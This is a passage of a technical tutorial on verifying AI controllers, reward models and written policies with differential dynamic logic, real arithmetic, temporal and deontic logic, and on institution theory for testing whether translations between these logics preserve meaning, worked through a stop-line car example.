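# Combining formal specifications written in different logics to verify AI controllers, reward models and policies

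## The three specifications and the logics they are written in

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as its designers intend. It needs a description of the system and a specification, a precise statement in some logic of what the system must do or be. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012) lists cars, aircraft, railways, robots and analogue circuits among the systems engineers have verified with one family of logics. An AI system that acts in the world is harder to verify because different people specify different parts of it for different reasons.

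One part is the controller, the program or neural network that chooses actions. For a car it decides how hard to accelerate or brake, and an engineer wants a proof that its choices never lead to a crash. Another is the reward model, a learned function that scores states, actions or outputs. Developers use those scores to train the controller, so they want the scores to rank good behaviour above bad. The system may also have a written policy: human-readable rules, drafted perhaps by lawyers or safety staff, that it must follow. (Researchers in reinforcement learning use "policy" for the controller's own decision function, which is a different thing.)

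The specifications for the controller, the reward model and the policy are usually each written in a different logic. Someone who has proved the controller safe, checked the reward model and formalised the policy therefore cannot simply join the three results with "and".

### Formulas, interpretations and proofs

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000), a logic typically has a formal language together with a deductive system, a semantics or both. The language has a vocabulary of symbols, called the signature, and rules for combining them into formulas. For example, if x and s are symbols for numbers, x ≤ s is a formula, and so is ¬(x ≤ s), which means "it is not the case that x ≤ s". The other common connectives are ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then". The quantifiers are ∀, which means "for all", and ∃, which means "there exists".

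A formula is true or false only under an interpretation, which fixes what its symbols stand for. For example, x ≤ s is true when x = 12 and s = 20, but false when x = 21 and s = 20. Logicians call an interpretation that makes a formula true a "model" of that formula, which is different from a machine-learning model. A formula is satisfiable if at least one interpretation makes it true, and valid if every interpretation does.

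A set of formulas, the premises, entails another formula, the conclusion, when no interpretation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. For example, over the real numbers, x + v²/10 ≤ s entails x ≤ s because v² is never negative, which we can see without trying values of v.

A proof is a finite series of steps from premises to conclusion, and a fixed set of rules determines which steps are allowed. The rules operate only on the symbols, so a machine can check each step. Soundness connects proof to truth, because in a sound system the premises entail everything that can be derived from them. A finite proof can therefore settle infinitely many situations. Completeness is the converse property, that every entailment has a proof. Classical first-order logic has both properties. Richer logics are often complete only in a weaker, relative sense, and a failed proof attempt in them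 may mean only that the prover has not found the proof yet.

### A car, a stop line and a bad test suite

The running example is invented and uses round numbers, but its physics follows published case studies. A car is at position x, in metres, and moves at speed v towards a stop line at position s. It can accelerate at up to A = 2 m/s² and brake at B = 5 m/s². The controller chooses an acceleration at least once every T = 0.5 s, and that acceleration applies until the next choice. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2025) verifies a similar car that drives towards a stop sign and has a controller written in Java. Platzer has an example in which the car must stop before a stoplight.

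A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate B stops after v/B seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it needs v²/(2B) metres to stop. At 10 m/s, with B = 5 m/s², that is 10 m. An obvious rule for the controller is to brake as soon as the braking distance is at least the distance left.

Suppose an engineer tests this rule with a car that cruises at 10 m/s and makes a decision every half second, or every 5 m. In the first test, the car starts 20 m from the line, decides at 20, 15 and 10 m, brakes at 10 m and stops exactly on the line. It also stops on the line from every other starting distance that is a multiple of 5 m and at least 10 m. But if it starts from 21 m, it decides at 21, 16, 11 and 6 m. At 11 m the braking distance is still shorter than the distance left, so the car keeps cruising. It brakes at 6 m and stops 4 m past the line.

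Adding the 21 m case to the test suite would still leave infinitely many starting positions and speeds untested. Platzer concludes that one bad run is good evidence that a system is unsafe, but no finite set of good runs can show that it is safe in all the situations nobody tried. Only a proof can cover those situations, but it concerns equations that somebody wrote down, in which the brakes deliver 5 m/s² every time, whereas tests can run on the actual car.

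### Deriving the braking rule

The obvious rule fails because it leaves out the time until the next decision. A correct rule has to allow for the worst case, in which the car accelerates at A for the whole interval T and only then brakes.

During the interval the car travels Tv + AT²/2 and reaches the speed v + AT. Braking from there takes (v + AT)²/(2B), which multiplies out to

v²/(2B) + (A/B)(AT²/2 + Tv).

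Adding the distance already travelled gives the total the car needs:

v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv).

The controller must brake whenever this total exceeds the distance left, s − x. At v = 10 m/s, the car would cover 5.25 m in the half second, reach 11 m/s and then need 12.1 m to stop, for a total of 17.35 m. The formula gives the same result, 10 + 1.4 × 5.25 = 17.35 m. The obvious rule allows only 10 m, which is 7.35 m too short.

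x + v²/(2B) is the car's stopping point, where it would come to rest if it braked now. The second term of the formula is the furthest the stopping point can move in one decision interval.

Teuber and colleagues use exactly this expression. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) uses a more general form with the same structure, in which the controller checks whether the distance to a critical position is at least the minimal safe distance for one decision cycle.

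The rule is somewhat cautious. A car that coasts for half a second at 10 m/s and then brakes needs only 5 + 10 = 15 m to stop, so between 15 m and 17.35 m the rule forces braking where coasting would have been safe. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) avoids this for a highway car by replacing A with the acceleration the controller has chosen. The stop-line car uses the simpler rule.

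### Differential dynamic logic for the controller

The controller's specification has to cover both a program that makes decisions at separate moments and a car that moves continuously between them. Differential dynamic logic (dL) can describe both, because its formulas contain programs that can include differential equations.

The program a := −B assigns the value −B to a, and a := \* assigns it an arbitrary value. The test ?φ lets the program continue only if φ is true. The program x′ = v, v′ = a & φ lets position x and speed v evolve for any length of time, as long as φ stays true. A semicolon runs one program after another, ∪ allows a free choice between two, and a star repeats a program zero or more times. For a program p, [p]φ is true in a state when φ holds after every execution of p from that state, and ⟨p⟩φ is true when φ holds after at least one.

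For the stop-line car, *ctrl* sets a to −B when the braking rule applies and otherwise to any value between −B and A. (A car at rest may also choose a = 0, a case Teuber and colleagues include as well.) The physics is

env = t := 0; (x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0),

where t is a clock that hands control back after at most half a second and v ≥ 0 keeps the car from reversing. The controller specification is then

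safe start → [(ctrl; env)\*] x ≤ s.

"Safe start" stands for v ≥ 0 and x + v²/(2B) ≤ s, with A, B and T positive. The premise is necessary because no controller can stop the car before the line if it starts 8 m away at 10 m/s.

Because the formula covers drives of any length, its proof uses an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that each round of the loop preserves. Here the invariant is that the stopping point lies at or before the line. If the car brakes at B, the stopping point stays where it is, because every metre the car advances shortens the remaining braking distance by a metre. If the car does anything else, the braking rule did not apply, so the stopping point had room to move as far as it can in one interval without crossing the line. The invariant therefore holds after every round, and it entails x ≤ s by the argument about squares given earlier. Teuber and colleagues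 checked the single-round version in KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for dL in which a person builds the proof and the machine checks each step.

The box in [p]φ concerns only the states in which p ends. But the evolution may stop at any moment and the loop after any round, so every state along the way is also the end of some shorter execution. The formula is therefore false if the car crosses the line in the middle of an execution, even if it then comes back.

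A safety formula can be valid even if the car it describes is useless, as a sign error in Platzer's survey accidentally illustrates. The printed condition for acceleration has x − m where the physics requires m − x, with m the position of the light. Since x − m is negative for a car approaching the light, the printed condition never allows it to accelerate. The safety formula is still valid, because a car that can only brake does not pass the light, so a prover would accept it. A formula with the diamond exposes the error. For instance, the formula stating that a car standing 100 m before the light can get within 1 m of it is true with the correct sign but false with the printed one. Platzer warns that controllers that never move are safe, and pairs his safety formula with one about what the car can reach.

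### Real arithmetic for the networks

A person can learn little about a neural network controller by reading its weights, but can state and check a relation between its inputs and outputs. First-order real arithmetic is enough for this. Its formulas consist of real numbers, addition, multiplication, comparisons, connectives and quantifiers, with no constructs for programs or time. Unlike dL, it is decidable. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can determine whether any of its sentences is true. No such algorithm exists for the same language over the integers.

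Prebet and colleagues show on a toy car how real arithmetic takes over from dL. The car is at a position p that must stay positive, and the network sets its velocity directly, at least once every T seconds. A proof in dL establishes, once, that the car is safe for ever if every choice v⁺ keeps p + Tv⁺ positive. What remains to check about the network is

p > 0 → p + Tv⁺ > 0

for every input p, with v⁺ the network's output. All the physics and all the repetition have gone into the dL proof, and a single inequality about one decision is left.

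Suppose the stop-line car's network outputs scores for braking, coasting and accelerating, and the car takes the action with the highest score, as the highway car of Prebet and colleagues does. The condition is that braking must score highest whenever the braking rule applies and the car can still stop at or before the line. At 10 m/s, this covers distances from 10 m up to, but not including, 17.35 m. The condition contains v², which is a practical nuisance because, according to Prebet and colleagues, the "classical" network verifiers do not support nonlinear arithmetic.

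The reward model is a network too, and real arithmetic also suits what one wants of it, namely that a lawful crossing scores above an unlawful one. Let the constructed reward model R take two numbers, the car's speed as it crosses and a signal w that is 1 if a police officer is waving the car through and 0 if not. The property is

∀v₁ ∀v₂: R(v₁, 1) > R(v₂, 0).

The reward model's condition compares its outputs for two inputs, whereas the controller's condition concerns one input at a time. It requires every lawful crossing to score higher than every unlawful one, whatever their speeds. A weaker version would compare only crossings at the same speed. Neither version constrains the controller, so a reward model can rank every pair of crossings correctly while the controller trained on it still crosses unlawfully.

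### Temporal and deontic logic for the written policy

Under the written policy for the example, the car must not cross the stop line unless an officer waves it through. If it crosses anyway, it must stop and report the crossing.

The first sentence concerns what happens over a whole drive, and linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for that. Amir Pnueli proposed it for verifying programs in 1977. An interpretation in LTL is a run, the sequence of states a system passes through, and the basic symbols are plain true-or-false statements such as *cross* and *wave*. The formula Gφ is true of a run if φ holds in every state from now on, Fφ if φ holds in some state now or later, and φ U ψ if ψ holds at some point and φ holds in every state until then. A natural rendering of the first sentence is

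G(cross → wave).

Another candidate, ¬cross U wave, looks just as close to the English but means something different. It is false of a run in which no officer ever appears and the car waits at the line forever, because U requires a wave eventually. It is true of a run in which the officer waves once and the car crosses an hour later.

The second sentence is harder to capture in LTL. One can write that every unlawful crossing leads to a stop and a report, and join this to the first formula with ∧. But if two cars cross unlawfully, and one stops and reports while the other drives off, the first formula is false of both runs. The conjunction is therefore also false of both, so the overall verdict doesn't distinguish between the two cars, although the policy does.

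Deontic logic keeps the distinction. It is the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, and of related notions listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006). In the usual notation, Oφ means that φ ought to be the case, Pφ that φ is permitted, and O¬φ that φ is forbidden. The operators look like those for necessity and possibility, but one difference is decisive for policies. Whatever is necessarily true is true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but Oφ can be true when φ is false, which means that someone has broken a duty.

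The policy becomes

¬wave → O¬cross

wave → P cross

(cross ∧ ¬wave) → O(stop ∧ report).

The last line is a contrary-to-duty rule, a duty that arises from breaking another one. Sets of such rules can lead to contradictions in standard deontic logic, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains. These formulas also do not represent time. "Must report" does not specify whether the car has a second or a week, so a serious formalisation has to add time.

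### Why the three do not simply add up

The three specifications concern the same car at the same line, but they share almost nothing that a proof could use. The controller's formula has real-valued symbols x, v, a and s, the reward model's has the network's input numbers, and the policy's has *cross*, *wave*, *stop* and *report*. None of them connects *cross* with x > s, or *wave* with w = 1, so somebody has to write those links down and defend them. Even the same letter can have different meanings. F is "eventually" in LTL and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, sometimes "forbidden" in deontic logic. Time is continuous in dL, a sequence of states in LTL, and absent from the reward property. If the LTL states are the car's decision moments, an officer's wave that lasts 0.3 s can fall between two of them and go unrecorded. The specifications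 also differ in what a violation does. A single execution that ends with x > s refutes the controller's claim, and a single badly ordered pair of crossings refutes the reward model's, but an unlawful crossing leaves the policy in force and triggers its last rule. Logicians have an abstract description of a logic, called an institution, that makes such differences explicit enough to test a translation. The example needs a translation because its specifications already treat crossing differently. The controller specification rules out every crossing, including those an officer permits, so a car that meets it never uses the permission in the policy, never has anything to report, and never makes any of the crossings that the reward model ranks.

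## How to test whether a translation between logics preserves meaning

Let d be the distance in metres from the car to the stop line. Over the real numbers, d > 0 does not entail d ≥ 1, because a car half a metre short of the line has d = 0.5. Over the integers the entailment holds, since no integer lies strictly between 0 and 1. If an engineer copies the car's specification symbol for symbol into a prover for integer arithmetic, the prover can correctly derive that a car short of the line has at least a metre left, but this conclusion does not hold for the actual car. The entailment holds only after the translation because integer arithmetic allows fewer interpretations of the same formulas.

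A test for translations therefore has to compare interpretations as well as formulas, in terms general enough to fit any two logics. The computer scientists Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall developed such terms in the late 1970s, when, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Institution Theory*, the number of logics used to specify software was growing very quickly. They called their description of a logic an institution. Theorem provers take a lot of work to build, so in *Institutions* (1992) Goguen and Burstall wanted to know when a prover for one logic can safely be used on sentences translated from another.

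### What an institution is

An institution consists of

- signatures, which are vocabularies, and maps between them, which rename, merge or add symbols;
- for every signature, a set of sentences that use its symbols;
- for every signature, a collection of interpretations of its symbols;
- for every signature, a satisfaction relation, written M ⊨ φ, which holds when the interpretation M makes the sentence φ true.

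Suppose a map σ from the signature {x, s} to the signature {pos, line, v} sends x to pos and s to line. It translates sentences from the first signature to the second, so x ≤ s becomes pos ≤ line. Interpretations go from the second signature to the first. Given pos = 12, line = 20 and v = 10, we look up each old symbol under its new name and drop v, which gives x = 12 and s = 20. Interpretations could not go the other way, because x = 12 and s = 20 do not determine the speed v.

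These parts must obey one axiom, the satisfaction condition. For every map σ, every sentence φ over the old signature and every interpretation M′ of the new one,

M′ ⊨ σ(φ) if and only if M′|σ ⊨ φ,

where M′|σ is M′ carried back along σ. In the example both sides hold, because 12 ≤ 20. Goguen and Burstall sum the condition up in a slogan, "Truth is invariant under change of notation."

The satisfaction condition can hold even when a translation erases a distinction. Suppose a programmer simplifies the written policy's vocabulary by translating both *stop* and *report* as a single symbol, *comply*. The sentence stop ∧ ¬report, which is true of a car that stops after an unlawful crossing but never reports it, becomes comply ∧ ¬comply, which nothing can satisfy. The condition still holds because every interpretation of *comply*, carried back to the original vocabulary, gives *stop* and *report*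 the same truth value. Interpretations in which the car fulfils only one of the two duties are therefore left out. Goguen and Burstall note more generally that an entailment may hold after a change of signature even though it did not hold before.

To apply this to the car, we need to express its logics as institutions. Goguen and Burstall show that first-order logic is an institution, and the real arithmetic of the network conditions is first-order logic with the numbers held fixed. *Asymmetric Combination of Logics is Functorial* (Neves, Madeira and colleagues, 2016) gives a method for building a temporal logic from any institution. Each interpretation in the new logic is an infinite sequence of interpretations of the base logic, one for each moment. Its sentences are built from those of the base logic using "not", "and", U and an operator X for "in the next state". The method yields LTL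 when the base is propositional logic. If we start from real arithmetic instead, we get a temporal logic that can express G(x ≤ s) using actual positions rather than true-or-false symbols.

### Comorphisms and the two directions of entailment

A signature map changes the vocabulary within one logic. A comorphism goes from one logic, the source, to another, the target. It turns each source signature into a target signature, each source sentence φ into a target sentence α(φ), and each target interpretation M′ back into a source interpretation β(M′). The three parts must fit together so that

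M′ ⊨ α(φ) if and only if β(M′) ⊨ φ.

They must also respect changes of notation, so that renaming first and translating afterwards gives the same result as the reverse order.

Before trying to prove this condition, it helps to look for small counterexamples. Neves and colleagues define a strict U, which ignores the present state, so φ U ψ requires ψ at some later moment. The more common U also counts the present. If the officer waves in the first state of a run and never again, ¬cross U wave is true with the common U and false with the strict one. Copying the letter U from one version of LTL to the other therefore violates the condition. The correct translation of the common φ U ψ is ψ ∨ (φ ∧ (φ U ψ)), with the strict U inside.

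Mossakowski, Diaconescu and Tarlecki (2009) prove in *What is a Logic Translation?* that a comorphism always preserves entailment from the source logic to the target. Suppose that a set of premises Γ entails φ in the source, and let M′ be any target interpretation that makes all of α(Γ) true. By the satisfaction condition, β(M′) makes Γ true, so it also makes φ true. By the same condition, M′ makes α(φ) true. Therefore α(Γ) entails α(φ).

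Inferring an entailment in the source from its translation in the target requires a further condition. Suppose that α(Γ) entails α(φ) in the target, and let M be a source interpretation that makes Γ true. If M is β(M′) for some target interpretation M′, then M′ makes α(Γ) true, hence also α(φ), and so M makes φ true. If no such M′ exists, this argument doesn't apply to M. Mossakowski and colleagues call a translation model-expansive when every source interpretation is β(M′) for some M′. They call it conservative when entailments hold in the source exactly when their translations hold in the target. A model-expansive comorphism is therefore conservative.

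The engineer's integer prover fails at this point. Let the source be quantifier-free real arithmetic and the target quantifier-free integer arithmetic. The translation leaves sentences unchanged, and β treats each integer value as a real number. The satisfaction condition holds because the truth of d > 0 depends only on the value of d. But β never produces a value between 0 and 1, such as d = 0.5, and every counterexample to the claim lies in that range. If quantifiers are allowed, the satisfaction condition itself fails, because ∃y (0 < y ∧ y < 1) is true over the reals and false over the integers. Entailment then no longer carries over even in the forward direction.

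A comorphism that is not conservative can still be used to find counterexamples. If the integer prover finds one, such as d = 1 for the claim that d > 0 entails d ≥ 2, then β turns it into a counterexample over the reals. An engineer can therefore use any comorphism to find faults in the source specification, but needs a conservative one to prove the specification correct.

If β reaches every source interpretation, then every entailment that holds after translation also holds in the source, but this condition is stronger than necessary. β only needs to reach at least one counterexample to each entailment that fails in the source. For example, if the rational numbers replace the integers, β still misses √2. But any finite set of linear inequalities with whole-number coefficients that has a real solution also has a rational one, so entailments between such inequalities that hold after translation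 also hold in the source. The restriction to linear inequalities matters because d·d = 2 has a real solution but no rational one, and the car's braking rule contains v².

"Translation" can thus mean several things. A merely syntactic translation is a rule for rewriting formulas that need not take interpretations into account. A conservative translation preserves entailments in both directions. Logicians often use "faithful" to mean conservative, but sometimes they also require a map between interpretations that explains why the entailments agree. Andrei Kolmogorov's 1925 translation from classical to intuitionistic logic shows the difference. Intuitionistic logic does not accept p ∨ ¬p in general, so copying classical formulas unchanged does not work. Kolmogorov instead put a double negation in front of nearly every part of a formula. Others had already shown that this translation is conservative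 when Mossakowski and colleagues supplied such a map, β, which they offer as a simpler explanation of why it works.

### Adding axioms on the target side

Many translations that lose interpretations need only some extra axioms in the target. Suppose the car's camera issues two separate reports, "wave" and "no wave", and sometimes issues neither. "No wave" then behaves like a weak negation that Mossakowski and colleagues discuss, where ¬φ is false whenever φ is true but may be true or false when φ is false. If an engineer copies the reports into classical logic, wave ∨ ¬wave becomes provable, although the camera may have reported nothing. The satisfaction condition holds here too, but β never produces the situation with neither report.

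The remedy is to give "no wave" its own symbol, n, and add the axiom *wave* → ¬n. In the general version, every sentence gets its own symbol. The map β now has to be defined only for target interpretations that satisfy the axiom, and one of them makes both *wave* and n false.

Obligations need an axiom too. Standard deontic logic treats Oφ as "φ holds in every ideal alternative to the present situation". The usual translation of modal logic into first-order logic, which Mossakowski and colleagues give as an example of a comorphism, makes this explicit. Each basic symbol becomes a property of situations, and a new symbol I(w, u) stands for "u is an ideal alternative to w". The first rule of the car's policy, ¬wave → O¬cross, becomes

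∀w (¬wave(w) → ∀u (I(w, u) → ¬cross(u))).

For standard deontic logic, we must add an axiom that every situation has at least one ideal alternative. Without it, the target logic allows situations with no ideal alternative, where every obligation holds vacuously. The car could then have both a duty to cross and a duty not to cross, which standard deontic logic rules out.

### Why a conservative translation may still be useless or wrong

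One can translate almost any logic conservatively without understanding it. The translation gives each source sentence its own symbol and adds an axiom for each source entailment. For example, if φ₁ and φ₂ entail φ₃, it adds p₁ ∧ p₂ → p₃. Mossakowski and colleagues prove that this translation is conservative whenever the source has countably many sentences and each entailment needs only finitely many premises. But whoever writes the axioms must already know every entailment, so a prover for the target logic would find no new ones.

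Jeřábek (2012), in *The ubiquity of conservative translations*, shows that even the axioms are unnecessary. He lists the source sentences and builds the translation of each from the translations of earlier ones, using the entailments among the source sentences. This gives a conservative translation of any such logic into classical propositional logic. The translation is computable if the source logic is decidable, but his bound on the length of a translated sentence is doubly exponential in the length of the original. He also proves that most non-classical logics can be the target, including intuitionistic, modal, temporal and fuzzy logics.

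There are exceptions, and they can depend on small details. Every logic the theorem covers translates conservatively into Kleene's three-valued logic with symbols for "true" and "false". The logic of paradox has the same three values but also accepts sentences with the middle value, and not even classical propositional logic translates into it conservatively. Jeřábek concludes that the mere existence of a conservative translation gives no useful information about how two logics are related. A reviewer should therefore ask for the translation itself and for a rule that computes it from the structure of each formula.

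The theorem does not cover the logic of the car's controller, because some entailments about loops need infinitely many premises. Mossakowski and colleagues use this fact to show that propositional dynamic logic, which has the boxes and loops of dL but no differential equations, has no conservative translation into classical propositional logic. "Safe after one round", "safe after two rounds" and so on together entail "safe after any number of rounds", but no finite selection of them does. Under the obvious braking rule from the stop-line example, a car that starts 1,001 m away at 10 m/s cruises through 199 safe rounds and then brakes too late. A conservative translation would preserve the infinite entailment. In propositional logic, finitely many of the translated premises would be enough to entail the conclusion. Because the translation is conservative, the matching finite set of original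 premises would also entail the original conclusion, which is false.

A translation can also be conservative, short and easy to compute, and still link a symbol to the wrong thing. Suppose we express the policy's G(cross → wave) in temporal logic over real arithmetic, so that it shares a vocabulary with the controller's specification. The obvious translation maps *cross* to x > s and *wave* to w = 1, and β computes the truth values from the numbers. The satisfaction condition holds. β also reaches every run of truth values, since we can put x on either side of s at each state, so the translation is conservative.

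The translated rule is also wrong, because a lawful crossing can violate it. In a run where the officer waves the car through and then goes home, x > s is true and w = 1 is false in every later state, which breaks the rule. We can see the mistake by applying β to this run, which turns it into one where the car keeps crossing in every later state with nobody waving.

A better choice translates *cross* as (x ≤ s) ∧ X(x > s), which holds in the last state before the car passes the line. The lawful run now satisfies the rule, but the translation is not conservative. After translation we can prove G(cross → X¬cross), because crossing in two successive states would require x to be on both sides of s in the same state. The policy's own logic allows two crossings in a row. The extra consequence is true of real crossings, so it makes sense to add it to the policy as an explicit assumption. β then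 reaches every run that the assumption allows, and the translation is conservative again.

When a translation with a sound satisfaction condition is not conservative, it usually relies on an unstated assumption. Whoever wrote the policy would presumably accept the assumption behind the better translation of *cross*. The translation for the integer prover assumed that distances are whole numbers of metres, which is unacceptable because real distances can fall between them.

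### Tools, and the logics that fit badly

The Heterogeneous Tool Set (Hets) uses a graph whose nodes are logics and whose arrows are comorphisms. If a proof obligation arises in a logic without a good prover, the user can move it along the arrows to a logic that has one. Hets was developed around CASL, a European specification language. The Object Management Group, an industry standards body, has since adopted a standard based on institution theory. The standard defines DOL, a language for combining specifications written in different logics and naming the translations between them.

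*The Onto-Logical Translation Graph*, by Mossakowski and Kutz, sets up such a graph for ontology languages, which describe the categories and relations of a subject area. In their framework, the union of two specifications over the same signature has exactly the interpretations that satisfy both. The car's three specifications cannot be combined this way until translations have brought them into one signature of one logic.

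H is a more specialised system, a language for specifying software whose state changes. *Introducing H, an institution-based formal specification and verification language* (Diaconescu, 2019) describes a prototype built on Hets. The user picks a base logic for the data, and H adds modal operators for the changes. At that point, the prototype's only verification method was to translate everything into first-order logic.

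Every node and every arrow in such a graph needs its own proof. Goguen and Burstall remark that the satisfaction condition is not entirely trivial even for equational logic, and Diaconescu warns that defining a logic as an institution can require rethinking its variables, quantifiers and signature maps. A machine can check these proofs. For example, Conor Reynolds used the interactive theorem prover Rocq, then called Coq, to formalise the institution for Event-B, a language that describes a system by its states and the events that change them. His development covers the satisfaction condition and a comorphism from first-order logic.

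General constructions also save work. Neves and colleagues prove once that their temporal construction yields an institution over any base logic, and they extend it to translations between logics. If β reaches every interpretation of the base logic, it also reaches every run, because we can choose a counterpart for each state separately. Errors in the base translation carry over too. If it confuses integers with reals, the temporal translation will let a prover derive G(d ≥ 1) from G(d > 0).

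In an institution, a model either satisfies a sentence or does not, so some logics fit the definition less well than others. Probabilistic logic can fit. Neves and colleagues build a version whose sentences compare probabilities, such as "the probability of an unlawful crossing is below 0.001", and are therefore either true or false. A quantitative logic that gives each formula a degree or a score does not fit directly. Its scores can be compared with a threshold, but this treats all scores above the threshold the same. Goguen and Burstall mention a proposal to let satisfaction take other values, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists many-valued truth among the later extensions of the theory.

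Defeasible rules, which hold until an exception turns up, are harder to handle. In every institution, extra premises can only exclude interpretations, so they never invalidate a conclusion that already follows. But "cars must wait at the line" supports the conclusion that this car must wait only until we learn that an officer is waving it through. According to Mossakowski and Kutz, institutions can cover such formalisms only indirectly. One way, which Mossakowski and colleagues mention for a wider class of logics, is to treat the claim "this conclusion follows from these premises" as a single sentence. Whatever follows from sentences of this kind still follows when more are added, but they describe arguments about cars rather than the cars themselves.

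The established institution-based languages that Diaconescu names, such as Maude, CASL and CafeOBJ, are for specifying software in general. None of them is a logic of neural networks or rewards. The car's reward property does not need such a logic, because first-order real arithmetic can treat R as an ordinary function symbol, and the trained network supplies its interpretation. This approach would not be enough for a claim about how training produced R.

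In *Learning-Infused Formal Reasoning*, Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026) propose using machine learning for the translation itself. Language models would suggest which parts of two specifications correspond, and symbolic methods would enforce the formal constraints. They present this as a research vision, not a working system. A suggested correspondence, such as *cross* with x > s, would still need the kind of check that revealed the case of the officer who went home.

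### A checklist for reviewers

1. List the symbols on both sides and where each source symbol goes. Look for two source symbols that end up as one, and for a letter such as U that has a different definition on each side.
2. Ask for the map β from target interpretations back to source interpretations. If the author has only a rule for rewriting formulas, nobody has yet tested the translation.
3. Try to break the satisfaction condition on small cases, such as a value exactly on a boundary or an event in the first state of a run. Then ask for a proof that covers every connective, quantifier and temporal or deontic operator in use.
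4. Find out what the target tool is for. Counterexamples come back through any comorphism, but proofs come back only through a conservative one.
5. If proofs must come back, look for source situations that β never produces, such as half a metre or a camera that reports nothing. For each one, either repair the translation or show that every false claim still has a counterexample elsewhere.
6. Write down every axiom added on the target side and every new consequence of the translation. Someone responsible for the source specification should accept or reject each of them.
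7. Take a few concrete target runs, at least one lawful and one unlawful, and apply β to them. Ask a person who knows the written policy whether the results describe what happened.
8. Check that an algorithm can compute the translation from the structure of a formula, without first deciding what the formula entails, and that the output is small enough for the prover.
9. Compare the translation in the proof with the one in the software. If they are separate pieces of work, test them against each other on the same formulas.

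## Turning a written policy into formal rules

The tests for translations compare two formal specifications. A written policy is in English, so no proof can show that a formula means the same as the sentence it came from. People have to decide what each sentence requires and then test the formula on cases. A misreading is easy to miss because all the later proofs can still be correct. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls the result a "confidently wrong certificate", a valid derivation of the answer to a different question.

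### From sentences to separate rules

The written policy for the stop-line car contains four rules.

- R1: The car must not cross the line.
- R2: The car may cross if an officer waves it through.
- R3: A car that has crossed unlawfully must stop.
- R4: A car that has crossed unlawfully must report the crossing.

The next step is to mark R1 as a prohibition, R2 as a permission, and R3 and R4 as obligations. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) distinguishes maintenance obligations, which must be met at every moment while they are in force, from achievement obligations, which need to be met only once. The ban on crossing is a maintenance obligation, and the duty to report is an achievement obligation. The duty to stop could be either, since the policy leaves open whether the car may drive on after stopping.

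We also need to record how the rules affect each other. R2 is an exception to R1, while R3 and R4 apply only after a breach of R1. Stopping and reporting might repair the breach, so that the car counts as compliant, or they might just be further duties. A statute may make this clear with a word such as "defence", but the stop-line policy has no such wording, so the analyst has to ask the policy's owner. Here we assume that stopping and reporting repair the breach.

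Every term then needs a definition that can be checked against sensor data or logs. *Stop* could mean that the car reaches speed zero, and *report* that the operator's server confirms a message. *Wave* is harder to define, because an officer may wave and then lower her arm two seconds before the car reaches the line. If *wave* is true only while her arm is moving, G(cross → wave) makes this crossing a breach. A better definition is that an officer has waved the car through and has not since signalled it to stop. A real body of law needs many such definitions. For Virginia's driving laws, *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) used a library of 352 basic statements that a language model drafted.

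The choice of a logic comes last because it depends on which exceptions, repairs and deadlines the rules turn out to contain.

### Exceptions and duties that follow a breach

If R1 and R2 are both ordinary premises, they contradict each other as soon as an officer waves, because the car is then both forbidden and permitted to cross. People who read the policy avoid the contradiction by treating R1 as defeasible, which means that its conclusion holds unless a stronger rule opposes it. In a defeasible deontic logic, we can write

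r₁: ⇒ O¬cross

r₂: wave ⇒ P cross

r₂ > r₁

The arrow ⇒ means "normally leads to", and the last line gives r₂ priority over r₁. A reasoner collects the rules whose conditions hold and, when their conclusions conflict, keeps the conclusion of the rule with priority. Without an officer, only r₁ applies, so the car must not cross. When an officer waves, r₂ also applies and defeats r₁. Adding this fact removes a conclusion, which cannot happen with classical entailment.

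Classical logic can imitate this if someone adds the exception to the general rule's condition, which turns R1 into ¬wave → O¬cross. The formula gives the right answers but no longer shows that there were two rules or which had priority.

Contrary-to-duty rules cause a different problem. Suppose the policy's owner adds that a car that does not cross must not file a report, because false reports waste time. For a car that crosses with no officer present, we have

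O¬cross

O(¬cross → ¬report)

cross → O report

cross

In standard deontic logic, Oφ and O(φ → ψ) entail Oψ, so the first two lines entail O¬report. The last two entail O report. Since standard deontic logic does not allow conflicting duties, the four lines are contradictory, although the rules are sensible. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle with this structure in 1963. The contradiction arises because standard deontic logic defines duties only by what holds in ideal alternatives, where the car has not crossed and has nothing to report. The duty to report, however, concerns the best the car can still do after crossing.

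The rule cross → O report also wrongly requires a report from a car that has an officer's permission to cross. Governatori therefore defines compensatory obligations, which take effect only when an act violates a duty in force, and fulfilling them makes up for the violation. On the reading chosen here, R3 and R4 are compensatory.

### Governatori's privacy act

Governatori's question is whether LTL can represent rules of this kind. Researchers often use it to check business processes and software agents against regulations. His example is a fictional privacy act based on Australian law. It forbids the collection of personal information (A) unless a court order authorises it (C). If an organisation collects personal information illegally but destroys it before accessing it (B), the destruction is a defence. The act also forbids the collection of medical information (D) unless the organisation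 is permitted to collect personal information. Its logical structure is

- A is forbidden, and B repairs a breach;
- if C, then A is permitted;
- D is forbidden;
- if A is permitted, then D is permitted.

An organisation with a court order complies whether or not it collects anything. An organisation without one complies fully if it collects nothing. If it collects personal information and then destroys it, it complies weakly, because destroying the information repairs the breach but does not make the collection permitted. If it collects medical information without a court order, it does not comply, whatever else it does.

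To translate the act, Governatori uses the LTL operator G ("always") for prohibitions, so "A is forbidden" becomes G¬A. Deontic logic typically treats an action as permitted when there is no duty to refrain from it. The matching LTL formula is ¬G¬A, which is equivalent to FA, so "A is permitted" becomes "A will eventually happen".

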